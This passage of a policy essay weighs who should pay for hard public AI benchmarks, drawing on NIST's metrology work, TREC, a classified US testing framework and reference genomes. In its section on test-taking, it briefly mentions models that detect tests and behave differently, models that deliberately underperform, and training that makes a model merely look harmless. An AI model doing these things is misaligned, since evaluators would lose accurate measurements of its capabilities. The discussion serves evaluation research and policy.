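Esposito and Zhang also claim that companies produce too many tests on which their own models look good. In their mathematical model, a company can use effort ℓ to change an item's weight from ω₀ to ω₀ + λℓa, where a indicates whether the item favours that company and λ measures how open the benchmark's design is to influence. Companies gain more from this effort when their sales, regulation or reputation depend more on the scores.

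A company seldom needs to change its model's weights to look better on evaluations. It can choose tests that leave out the skills its model lacks, or drop a benchmark when a rival takes the lead. So the market could have plenty of tests but too few that are both hard and independent.

The support for this claim is mostly theoretical, since the paper does not count flattering benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and finds misaligned incentives and commercial and competitive pressures that favour record scores over wider social concerns. That is decent evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't show how often companies give in to it.

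Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, provides at least one good counterexample. It published *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which tests whether AI-written code meets the standards of open-source maintainers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored 23.9%, down from 50.0% on the previous version of the test, while Opus 5.5 dropped only nine points. These results suggest that Cognition did not design the test to flatter its own model.

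Cognition may have risked less than a company that depends on selling its own model. A benchmark that shows how much coding work AI still gets wrong also advertises Cognition's knowledge of that work. The case shows that companies can publish unflattering results, though perhaps only when those results don't threaten their main product.

### What a maker can earn

A benchmark's owner can keep the items secret so that nobody can run the test without its help. It can then charge for each run or use the test to attract clients. This makes the evaluation resemble a club good, and α rises.

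Keeping test items secret weakens the public-goods argument but doesn't remove it. The owner can most easily sell runs of the evaluation, but once anyone publishes a result, everyone can use it for free. The owner could also sell the results privately, but then the evaluation would no longer be public, and the buyers would benefit partly because other people couldn't read the results.

Benchmark makers also earn reputation. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared collection of benchmarks for Latin America that would reward contributors with recognition and publicity. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, suggests that reputation may even correct a shortage, because if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would enjoy a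 huge premium.

Companies do seem to respond to this kind of reward. Besides FrontierCode, there is *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* from Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data and lists the test under its grants for open benchmarks. It has 122 public tasks from 55 fields of professional work, and the best agent passes 45.9% of them. Two companies have therefore put their names on hard public tests that the best models fail more than half the time, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim that the market won't supply such tests.

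However, both tests measure work that customers want to buy. A coding company gains from being known for judging code, but a test of whether a model can escape human control has no similar customer base. A benchmark also builds its maker's reputation mainly while it is new, and somebody still has to replace the items and test new models after the publicity fades.

Developers want good tests because they need to measure their models' performance to improve it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, assumes that the big companies have well-funded internal test suites and don't rely heavily on the results of outside benchmarks. A developer with its own tests can meet its needs without publishing them. Esposito and Zhang argue that organizations solve the same evaluation problem separately, at great total cost, without adding to a shared stock of tests.

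Developers sometimes pay outsiders as well. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### Money, time and people

The public-goods argument implies that more money would produce more hard tests. Several people who build them think that other things limit them more.

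MirrorCode, a coding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, had funding and still ran into trouble. It asks an AI agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code, using documentation, some sample tests, and unlimited runs of the original program. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program gives exactly the right output on every test, including hidden tests that make up about a third of the total. Adamczewski liked the format because the builders could make it harder by choosing bigger programs, in principle up to the size of the Linux kernel.

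He expected the benchmark to be very hard, but AI improved so quickly that models could do many of the early tasks before it was finished. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, though this is not a measured human baseline.

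MirrorCode was only partly saturated when the full version came out in mid-2026. Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The public leaderboard now leaves out the smallest programs. MirrorCode is a fairly good test by Esposito and Zhang's definition, because many of its items are near the limit of what models can do, but it left much less room for improvement than its builders had planned.

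More money could have sped up the project if suitable engineers were available. Adamczewski was the main person on it with a lot of engineering experience, and he thinks that three such engineers would have made it much faster. But even with more money, the builders couldn't have known how good models would be by the time they finished.

In April 2026, a critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models. The critics thought this was easy to fix because METR had the money. A METR researcher agreed that the gap was a real problem but replied that long tasks are hard to make and "not just a monetary expense". MirrorCode had been one attempt to fill the gap, but it turned out to be partly saturated and less representative of METR's existing tasks. Another reply noted that even the incomplete human baselines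 for METR's older suites had taken several researcher-years.

Some projects are limited mainly by a shortage of ideas. Epoch AI also makes a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Many mathematicians can contribute at once, but Burnham reviews every problem himself. The harder part is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by computer, and AI systems haven't been very good at suggesting them.

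Daniel and colleagues go further and call access to experts the binding constraint. They argue that a benchmark needs someone who knows what a correct answer is in the field, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer. Few people have all four skills, so doctors, lawyers and farmers' advisers who could judge the answers never get to write the questions. On this account, spending more on the other skills doesn't help while these experts are shut out. The argument is plausible for regional benchmarks, but Daniel and colleagues have a stake in it because they run the platform they propose as part of the solution. A funder could also hire the other three specialists to work with each expert.

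More money can also shorten development time somewhat, because different people can write different tasks in parallel. Adamczewski guesses, with little confidence, that AI tools roughly double the speed of his own work. Burnham recommends testing a few sample tasks before spending months on the rest. He also thinks a benchmark that is already saturated on release is still worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. A saturated benchmark would be less useful for supporting a safety claim that a model cannot do something.

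Epoch AI and METR are unusually well funded, so they may well run out of people and time before money, while a university team will probably run out of money first. If the supply of experts is fixed in the short run, part of a large new fund would go to raising their pay instead of producing more tests. In that case, a smaller budget that lasts for years might achieve more than a sudden large one.

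### Could more hard tests do harm?

A different objection is that the world may be better off with fewer hard benchmarks. A benchmark can show investors that AI is commercially useful, and it gives researchers a target to work toward. People who think AI is already advancing too fast to be safe may consider both effects harmful.

Supporters of benchmarks make a similar point approvingly. Daniel and colleagues describe software that takes a benchmark and an AI system and searches for changes to the prompts or workflow that raise the score. Without a benchmark, the software has no score to raise. This tuning doesn't retrain the model, so it is weak evidence about the pace of frontier AI, but it shows how a test can directly improve a system's performance.

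Before Coefficient Giving offered grants for tests of AI agents, it considered the risk that they would speed up AI development. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, expected the grants to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater, because good measurements could help convince people that powerful AI was near and help developers decide when to take precautions. To check that she wasn't imposing a harmful project on people who knew better, she sent a survey to 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports 30 replies, of which 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

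The survey shows that informed people mostly didn't want to stop the grants. It doesn't show that they were right about the grants' effects. Cotra also asked them to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers don't show that they thought the grants were the best use of the money.

Two of the more doubtful respondents gave different reasons. Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", thought evaluations might well give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if a test revealed a dangerous ability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought the answer depended on what the grants paid for. A $5 million training run for game-playing agents seemed bad to him, while projects under about $1 million were probably good on balance.

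Coefficient Giving awarded $25 million before the programme closed. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* says frontier models have since been tested on several of the resulting benchmarks before release. This is evidence that the grants produced something useful for safety. It also means developers had access to the benchmarks, which is what the critics feared.

If developers already have strong internal tests, as Burnham supposes, another public benchmark may help them little while giving everyone else a lot of information. That is a good answer to the worry about speed. But developers who gain little from public tests also have little reason to pay for them, so anyone who gives this answer can't also rely on developers' demand to fund the tests.

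To see how this worry changes the earlier sums, suppose every dollar spent on testing also did $4 of harm by speeding up unsafe AI. Society should then maximise 20√I − 5I, and the best level of spending falls from $100 million to $4 million. The single producer in the example already spends exactly that, so there would be no shortage.

This harm probably varies a lot between tests. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which have a clearer safety purpose and do less to advance AI in general. Developers are more tempted to aim for high scores on a public coding benchmark, which is also the kind of test that companies already produce without outside money.

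### What evidence would help

Counting the unsaturated public tests in each subject could be a first step toward explaining why hard tests are scarce. If the main problem is that test makers capture too little of the value they create, the gaps should be largest where there are few paying customers, such as in tests for loss of control, and smallest in coding. If the main problem is a shortage of expertise, tests should also be scarce in advanced mathematics, even though developers are keen to show what their models can do there. The count would have to allow for biological tests that their makers keep secret for safety reasons.

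The recent large donations to METR and Epoch AI offer a rough test of whether money is the limit. If it is, both organizations should soon produce more hard tasks at about the same cost per task, and the tasks should still leave models plenty of room to improve when released. If people are the limit, pay will rise faster than output. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found that AI R&D capabilities were becoming harder to measure, in METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But METR had announced its new funding only three months earlier, too short a time to build a suite of long tasks. Epoch AI has already produced another hard test, InnovationEval. Owen (2026) reports early results from it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and concludes that AI cannot yet do so.

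To test whether companies design benchmarks that favor their own models, researchers could compare how each company's models rank on its own benchmarks and on everyone else's. If the models consistently ranked higher on their own company's benchmarks, that would support Esposito and Zhang, but it could also happen because companies test the skills they have chosen in good faith to work on.

The effect on AI progress is the hardest to measure. Researchers could track two similar skills, publishing a benchmark for one and keeping the test for the other secret. If models then improved faster at the published skill, including on fresh tasks outside the benchmark, publishing it probably steered their training. But as Burnham points out, a developer might happen to buy training material that resembles the secret test. The difference would then disappear for reasons outsiders couldn't see.

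## Taxpayers should pay: the metrology institute as a model

If the makers of hard public tests capture only part of the tests' value, taxpayers could make up the difference, since many people who benefit from a published test pay taxes. Governments have funded other kinds of measurement this way for more than a century, mainly through national metrology institutes. These laboratories maintain a country's units of measurement, so that a kilogram or a volt means the same thing in every factory and hospital.

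### The case for public money

Supporters of public funding begin by noting that many people can use the same measurement. A published result on what an AI model can do may help a hospital considering buying the model, a bank checking its defences and a legislator drafting a law. Charging for the result would exclude some users, even though sharing it with them costs nothing extra. Taxation collects from everyone, which solves the free-rider problem, at least within one country.

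Regulators also need their own tests. An inspector doesn't check a shop's scales with the shopkeeper's weights. When Anthropic's tests became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the company surveyed its own researchers instead, and a government with a harder test could have checked their answer. The need is more pressing in the EU now that the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because an authority that can fine a company needs evidence that the company didn't produce.

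The sums are also small beside what governments spend on the AI and chip industries. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories in the US, through a programme run by an office within NIST. That is about 3,500 times the roughly $11 million that CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has this year. India approved over $1.2 billion for its national AI programme in 2024, much of it for computing power. Governments can therefore afford hard tests, though these comparisons don't establish that the tests are worth the money.

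Some supporters argue from national competition. *Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation's submission to the White House, recommends a permanent benchmarking hub at NIST or another agency. The hub would coordinate testing across government, keep a portfolio of important benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers. It would also work with outside benchmark makers, following the model of American research funding, instead of building everything itself. The foundation makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, so it might receive some of the hub's funding.

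A government can pay for a test without writing it. Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation. They apply these in two steps, first to identify the organizations capable of the work and then to identify those suited to it. A company may be very capable of testing its own model but unsuitable because it has a conflict of interest. A government might build a test itself if it needs classified knowledge, and give a university a grant to write one in mathematics.

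Governments can also make a test matter in ways that other funders can't. A health ministry could refuse to buy any diagnostic system that scores below a set threshold on a test in the national language, based on the country's own clinical guidelines. Developers would then have a reason to improve their models for that country, even if it was far too small to train a frontier model. This works better for useful skills than for safety. Companies will train for any score they need to make a sale, and that training may improve a model's medical skills, but on a safety test it may only teach the model to look harmless.

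### How a metrology institute works

A metrology institute makes the most accurate measurements in the country and passes that accuracy on through a chain of comparisons. A factory that weighs the ingredients of a medicine, for example, checks its scales against reference weights. A commercial laboratory has calibrated those weights against better ones, which the institute has calibrated in turn. The uncertainty is calculated at every step, and it grows as the chain gets longer. Metrologists call this traceability. The factory may never deal with the institute, and the patients who take the medicine have probably never heard of it, but both rely on its work.

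NIST is the US's national metrology institute. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it offers over 575 calibration services and more than 1,000 reference materials, which are samples whose composition or properties NIST has measured very accurately. More than 400 of its technical staff help write standards in over 100 organizations.

The UK's equivalent is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which the government owns. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology pays for its core work through the National Measurement System programme. NPL also earns income from calibrations, contract research and training. The same department pays for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems.

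The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, helps national metrology institutes check that their measurements agree. In a typical comparison, several institutes measure the same object and publish how far each result lies from an agreed value. An 1875 treaty set up the bureau, and more than 60 member states now pay annual dues on a scale adapted from the one the United Nations uses, so richer countries pay more. The dues total only a little over €10 million a year because the national institutes do most of the measuring.

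NIST's budget shows how the costs of this work fall on taxpayers and users.

| Core metrology at NIST, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers: research on measurement | 309.9 | 253.1 | 204.5 |
| Taxpayers: measurement services | 78.9 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Fees and other reimbursed work | 157.1 | 152.1 | 152.5 |

In 2026 Congress provided $332.0 million of the $484.1 million total, or about 69%. Taxpayers' real share is higher, because some of the reimbursed work is research that other federal agencies order from NIST. Sales of reference materials are probably a small part of the last row, since OMB, the White House budget office, listed about $24.5 million for the whole programme in 2019.

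### A jar of limestone

One of NIST's reference materials is a 70-gram jar of powdered limestone that contains clay. A cement maker might buy it to check its instruments. Its chemists analyse the powder, compare their figures for calcium or silicon with those on NIST's certificate, and adjust the equipment if the two differ.

To make a material like this, NIST obtains a large batch of rock and has it crushed, sieved and blended until every jar should hold the same mixture. Analysts test jars from across the batch to check this. They then measure the composition by more than one method, often with help from outside laboratories, so that an error in one method will show up as a disagreement. Statisticians combine the results into a certified value and an uncertainty for each component. NIST then stores and sells the jars, and keeps checking the material for changes.

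The jar cost $989, or about $14 a gram, in NIST's 2020 *SRM Catalog Price List*. Ordinary limestone costs a few cents a kilogram, so the buyer is paying almost entirely for information about the powder. NIST's *SRM Pricing Policy* (2012) bases the price of each new batch on its actual production cost, plus overheads and surcharges. According to NIST's administrative manual (2002), a revolving fund pays for production, and sales can then replenish it. The U.S. Code's *Cost recovery authority* requires fees that at least meet its cost-recovery rules and sends any excess to the Treasury, so NIST can't choose a lower price or make a profit.

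The fee doesn't cover everything behind the certificate. Taxpayers pay for much of the laboratories' upkeep and for most of the research into how to measure such things accurately, which also supports hundreds of other materials and calibrations.

This division follows the economics quite closely. NIST charges for a jar of limestone, which is a private good, and asks Congress to fund the knowledge of how to analyse limestone, which is a public good.

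The metrology institute is a model of mixed funding. A government that financed AI evaluations the same way would pay for inventing test methods, writing tasks and publishing results, which are hard to sell. A developer that wanted its model tested would pay for the computing and staff time. The American statute covers "other comparable services" as well as calibrations, so NIST may already be able to charge for testing models, though lawyers could argue about whether an AI evaluation is comparable to a calibration.

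The price policy would be harder to apply to benchmarks, because reference materials last much longer. The limestone's certificate dates from 2005, and NIST's 2020 list also includes a cast iron with a certificate from 1970 and a steel with one from 1966. Many benchmarks saturate within two years.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a material and a benchmark each cost $500,000 to make and each attract 50 buyers a year. To recover that cost, each buyer would have to pay $500 for the material if it sells for 20 years, but $5,000 for the benchmark if it lasts two. A large developer wouldn't notice the difference, but a university group might. A government that wanted academics to use its tests would probably have to cover more of the production cost than NIST does with limestone.

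### What a shared test is worth

The best evidence on the value of a publicly funded benchmark comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992 to test search software. NIST gives participating teams a large collection of documents and a set of topics, and each team returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST pools the top-ranked documents from all the teams and has human assessors judge which are relevant. It then scores every system against those judgements and publishes the results. The documents, topics and judgements remain available for later research.

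In 2010 RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, published a study that NIST had commissioned, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. Brent Rowe and colleagues surveyed and interviewed search researchers in companies and universities about what TREC had been worth to them. They compared the total benefit with what NIST and its partners had spent, and concluded that each dollar had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for American researchers.

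That ratio leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Rowe and colleagues also attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC, and estimated that this had saved users up to three billion hours. Even at $1 an hour, that time would be worth many times what the programme cost. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most of the benefit went to people who had never heard of TREC, as we would expect from the public-goods argument.

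The study has several weaknesses. It relies on what researchers remembered and how they priced it, and people who had received free data for years had some reason to price it generously. It also compares TREC with an imagined world without it. Search companies had a strong commercial interest in good tests, so some of them might have built a shared one anyway. The claim about a third of all progress in web search rests on an even harder comparison. The figures also describe the average return on money already spent, but a government deciding whether to double its budget needs to know the return on the additional money.

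NIST also chose which of its programmes economists would study, and it may have chosen ones that looked successful. Two studies from 2000 estimated benefits of about 4.5 times the cost for cholesterol standards and about 113 times the cost for reference materials used to measure sulphur in fuel. These results support the view that public measurement often pays for itself, but they vary too much to predict what a new kind of test would return.

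The TREC result is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Rowe and colleagues counted faster and cheaper progress in search as the benefit, which few people would regret, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would count some of the same effect as a harm. The study also had no reason to include the main benefit of a safety test, which is preventing the release of a dangerous model. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low for tests of dangerous capabilities, and nobody has produced a comparable estimate for them.

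### How far government AI evaluators follow the model

CAISI is the government evaluator most like a metrology institute because it is part of one. The administration wants to give it about $16 million more for 2027, with $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The request includes 34 new posts, among them five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity, with listed salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. CAISI would be trying to recruit them from companies that pay much more.

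NIST has published targets for this money. With the increase, it plans to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without the increase, it plans to publish four, rising to five. Over five years, that is 54 reports instead of 23. If Congress repeated the $16 million each year and all of it went to reports, the extra 31 would cost about $2.6 million each. The true cost is presumably lower, since the money would also pay for standards work, equipment and tests that never lead to a report.

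Few evaluators make such specific promises about publication, and Congress could check whether CAISI met a target of this kind. But the target counts reports without specifying how hard their tests should be, so CAISI could meet it by running saturated benchmarks on twelve models a year. CAISI has also recently stopped publishing its research, so its record gives little reason for confidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute has more money but follows the metrology model less closely. It is part of a government department, while NPL is a separate organization with its own board. It gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and publishes research and some test results. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with developers, who can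 presumably withdraw, whereas NPL doesn't need anyone's permission to measure length.

The EU AI Office is a regulator, and the evaluation tools it is buying will stay private to the Commission. That makes it more like a customs service that buys its own chemical tests than a metrology institute. The tools may serve the regulator well, but other people can't calibrate their own work against them. Unlike metrology institutes and the other two evaluators, though, the office has the legal power to evaluate a model whether or not its developer agrees.

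None of the three sells tests to a wide range of users at a price based on cost. AI testing also has no real counterpart to the BIPM. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings government bodies together and has organized joint tests, but no treaty obliges its members to pay dues for a common laboratory. Governments already pay for AI evaluations, but they have mostly bought tests for their own use, whereas a metrology institute mainly produces references that anyone can use.

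### Budgets and leaders change

Critics of public funding can point to NIST. NIST (2025) asked Congress for $831.9 million for fiscal year 2026, about $628 million less than Congress had provided two years earlier. The request for 2027 would reduce research on basic measurement by a fifth in one year. It would cut back or end programmes including environmental metrology, nanomaterials, health science and firearm forensics. Spending on measurement services would stay level, so the cuts would fall on work that NIST can't sell and that no one else is likely to fund.

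The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and gave it a mission that stresses American competitiveness. According to the 2027 budget request, the money for published evaluations would promote AI "that protects free speech and American values", and CAISI would give special attention to Chinese models. There may be good reasons to test for political bias and to study a rival's technology, but a future administration could favor different values, and results on the same benchmark should not depend on which administration is in office.

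Legislatures can soften these swings, but not reliably. For 2026, the administration requested $707.2 million for NIST's research, a cut of 17.5%, but Congress provided $843.9 million, a cut of only 1.6%, according to a NIST (2026) budget presentation. For 2027, Gates and Szakal report that a House bill would give the same laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested.

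Politics can also favour a testing body, as the proposed increase for CAISI shows, but a later administration with different priorities may cut the funding while the tests still need upkeep. A government could reduce this risk by committing funds for several years or by paying an outside organization under a long contract. Treaty dues, which have sustained the BIPM since 1875, through two world wars, may be the most stable arrangement, though negotiating a similar treaty for AI would take years.

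### A testing framework that the public can't read

A more serious objection is that governments may keep what they learn to themselves. The US provided a clear example in 2026.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence. NIST, the government's measurement institute, has only a consulting role in this part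 of the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear. The classified process is therefore an added task without its own budget. The analysis also notes that NIST's earlier agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

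The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework said, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case from the plaintiff's side. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

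The lawsuit has produced very little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, looked through a first batch of 132 pages and found nearly everything of interest redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the legal authority for it. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

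The government did have to list the records. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). To withhold them, the government cited exemptions for information that is classified or protected by other statutes, and for privileged internal documents. The public therefore doesn't know the framework's criteria.

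Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers have read the rules, while makers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. That lets the large developers prepare for what the government will look for, while a company that hasn't seen the rules may discover late that its model is covered. The review may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This might make a developer reluctant to refuse a review.

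Some of this could reasonably be classified, because a detailed cyber test could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train on the items if they leaked. These reasons apply to the test items and some of the results, but much less to the general rules, such as who decides, what kinds of ability count, and how a developer can challenge a decision. NIST publishes the method behind its limestone certificate without giving away the jars of limestone. A testing agency could likewise describe how it measures cyber ability while keeping secret the software flaws it uses in its tests.

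The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but adding an outside check. At present the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

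That would probably catch some errors but cause some delay. It wouldn't help a hospital, a foreign regulator or a university researcher, who would still see no results. To help them, the legislature has to attach conditions to the money. Congress could, for example, fund CAISI on condition that it publishes the method and results of a minimum number of hard evaluations, and leave the NSA's tests classified. The framework shows that taxpayers can fund an evaluation without its results becoming public, but not that someone else should pay.

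### A kilogram doesn't study for the test

The last objection is that an institute that excels at measuring passive objects may not be good at evaluating AI models. A block of metal weighs the same whether or not its owner knows how the institute will weigh it. But an AI developer can train a model on test items or close imitations of them, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

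Metrologists have dealt with references that change, but never with ones that change because somebody is measuring them. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by roughly 50 micrograms. Metrologists replaced the cylinder with a definition based on a constant of nature. AI ability has no such constant, so a benchmark can't have a permanent replacement.

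Other government tests do face products that adapt. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it was running. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software couldn't detect the testing. The case supports both sides of the argument, because a public test with a predictable procedure failed for years and a less predictable measurement worked.

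TREC is a more encouraging precedent, because it shows that NIST, a metrology institute, has been testing adaptable software for more than 30 years. Search companies and universities adapted their systems to TREC, which was partly meant to help them improve. But NIST wrote new topics for each round, and its assessors judged the documents after the teams had submitted their results, so nobody could train on the answers.

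This method protects against memorised answers, though not against a model that deliberately underperforms. It also requires a steady supply of new test items. Fifty new search topics and a few weeks of judging are affordable every year, but new human baselines for a suite of long agent tasks could take about a tenth of CAISI's current budget each time. A government that wants to copy TREC for frontier AI has to budget for new test items as a running cost.

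## Research funders and philanthropists should pay: the reference genome as a model

Research funders, such as charitable foundations and public grant agencies, can decide on a proposal in weeks and require grantees to publish the results. A legislature can take more than a year to fund a new test, and an agency may then keep the results secret. Geneticists have relied on grants from research funders for decades. These grants paid for much of the work on the reference genomes, which laboratories around the world use every day and anyone can download for free.

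### Why a grantmaker might do better

Models improve quickly, so a funder's speed matters. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. That is much sooner than an appropriation from Congress would come, though a reply isn't yet a grant. Open Philanthropy expected to give most projects between $200,000 and $5 million, for six months to two years.

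A foundation also has no AI model to sell, so it loses no customers by paying for a test that makes every developer look bad, and it has no reason to charge for the results. It can therefore act like the planner in Esposito and Zhang's model and count all of a test's social value. But philanthropists decide for themselves what is valuable, and the public can't vote them out.

Having many donors also helps, because an evaluator that depends less on each donor can more easily publish results that one of them dislikes. METR argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy.

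### Who pays for reference genomes

A reference genome is a DNA sequence that geneticists use as a common map. A sequencing machine reads a patient's DNA in fragments. Software finds where each fragment fits on the reference, then lists the places where the patient's DNA differs, which geneticists call variants. Two laboratories can compare their lists easily only if both used the same reference.

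The Genome Reference Consortium has maintained the standard human reference genome since the late 2000s. Its main members have been the Wellcome Sanger Institute and the European Bioinformatics Institute in England, Washington University in St. Louis, and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Their budgets are separate. Wellcome, a charity, supports the Sanger Institute, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs NCBI and has given grants to Washington University. Curators at the sequencing institutes investigate and correct apparent errors that users report, and the two bioinformatics centres supply databases and software. The last full version dates from 2013. The consortium has since released small patches and postponed a full replacement while geneticists consider newer kinds of reference.

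One of these is the work of the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium. About 70% of the standard reference genome comes from one man, so it represents human genetic variation poorly. The consortium is building one from hundreds of people. In 2019 NIH's genome institute announced about $29.5 million for the work over five years. Washington University leads a centre that coordinates the project and maintains the reference, and the University of California, Santa Cruz leads the team that produces new sequences. A first draft, based on 47 people, came out in 2023.

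A five-year grant can pay to build a reference, but the reference still needs maintenance after the grant ends. Two databases that biologists use similarly show what can happen when funding stops. The US National Science Foundation phased out its support for TAIR, the main genetic database for the plant Arabidopsis, and by 2014 TAIR was charging universities and companies for subscriptions. It now makes new data free only after a year. FlyBase, which covers fruit flies, abruptly lost its American funding in 2025 when the government cancelled Harvard's research grants, and it asked its users for donations. The human reference has been safer because the Sanger Institute and NCBI have their own long-term budgets.

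A year's delay, a nuisance for plant geneticists, would take up half the useful life of an AI benchmark that stays hard for two years. Funders of AI tests therefore have a reason to support lasting organizations as well as individual projects, as Coefficient Giving does with its general grants to Epoch AI.

### Genome in a Bottle, step by step

Genome in a Bottle, a consortium hosted by NIST, is the closest parallel to an AI benchmark. A reference genome gives laboratories a map but doesn't show how accurately they have read a particular person's DNA. According to NIST, different sequencing and analysis methods often disagree at hundreds of thousands of positions in the same genome. NIST's *Genome in a Bottle Consortium* explains that geneticists had no widely accepted standard for settling these disagreements when NIST began organizing the consortium in 2012.

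The members include government agencies such as NCBI, academic sequencing groups, makers of sequencing technology and clinical laboratories. Diagnostics World News (2015) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to judge whether genetic tests work, helped pay for the project.

The consortium first needed DNA that every laboratory could obtain. It chose a cell line called NA12878, which came from one woman's blood cells. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, hosts a free copy of the data. Its page *Genome in a Bottle Consortium (GIAB)* describes the DNA as coming from one large, well-mixed batch of cells. Each tube therefore contains nearly the same material, like the jars of limestone.

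Researchers then sequenced the DNA repeatedly with different technologies. Each type of machine makes characteristic mistakes, such as miscounting a long run of the same letter, that another type may not make. For the first set of agreed answers, Justin Zook of NIST and colleagues combined 14 datasets from five technologies. They used seven programs to place the fragments on the map and three to identify variants.

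The team generally accepted the answer where the datasets agreed. Where they disagreed, it looked for signs that some data were unreliable at that position, such as fragments that fitted the map badly, and set those data aside. If that didn't settle the conflict, it left the position out. Bio-IT World's *Genome in a Bottle Benchmark Published* (2014) reports that the team also excluded some whole regions, especially those with large structural differences. By May 2015, when NIST released the DNA as a reference material, the consortium knew almost 80% of this genome with high confidence, according to Diagnostics World News.

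A laboratory can buy a tube, process it like a patient's sample, and compare the result with the published answers, only in the regions that the consortium trusts. In an invented example, those regions contain 3,000,000 known variants, and the laboratory reports 2,990,000 variants, of which 2,985,000 are correct.

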